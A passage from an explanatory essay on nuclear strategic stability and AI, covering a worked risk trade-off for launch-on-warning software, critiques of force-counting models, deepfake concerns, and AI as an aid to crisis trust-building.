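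Other disagreements are about how much weight to give each kind of stability. Suppose better warning software would let B rely on launch on warning. Over ten years, this would cut the chance of a deliberate attack on B from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but raise the chance that B starts a nuclear war by mistake from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. Two leaders who accepted these estimates could still disagree about the software. One who thought both outcomes equally bad would favour it, because the total risk would fall from 1.2 to 1 percent. One who thought starting a nuclear war by mistake was twice as bad as suffering a deliberate attack would refuse it, because the total would rise from 1.4 to 1.5 with that risk counted double.

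Arms races are even harder to include in such a calculation because some of their costs are financial. A government would have to decide how many billions it would spend to reduce the chance of war by a tenth of a percentage point.

### Whether the vocabulary itself misleads

Yost and Keith Payne, an American strategist (not the Payne who ran the language-model games), reject this way of thinking. In their view, political aims decide whether states go to war, and the characteristics of their forces matter much less. Britain and France could each destroy the other's cities, but neither would expect a nuclear attack if the other developed software that could find its submarines. A government determined to conquer its neighbour might take risks that analysts would never predict by comparing forces.

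Politics does enter the models, because what a state wants affects G and its suspicion of a rival affects its estimate of the chance of attack. If that estimate is close to zero, as between Britain and France, a low critical probability hardly matters. But analysts can't work out either quantity from the models, and they may give too much attention to missiles because missiles are easier to count.

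AI could influence politics without changing any weapon, and that influence would not show up in a count of surviving warheads. Sethi worries about a fabricated video in which a national leader threatens a nuclear attack. In Erskine's report, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes raise the more hopeful possibility that AI could help leaders recognise when a rival is acting out of fear and when their own behaviour has caused that fear. They explore this idea through thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that alarmed some Soviet officials. They also warn that leaders who rely too much on data may neglect the personal contact through which trust develops.

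Acton's position offers a reply, because he treats stability as only one of several criteria for judging a policy. The reply is sound as long as nobody treats a judgment about stability as a forecast of war or peace. Software that gives neither side a new reason to strike first could still enter service in a year when war is likely. A government could also accept that a system makes crises slightly more dangerous but buy it because it sees no other way to protect an ally.
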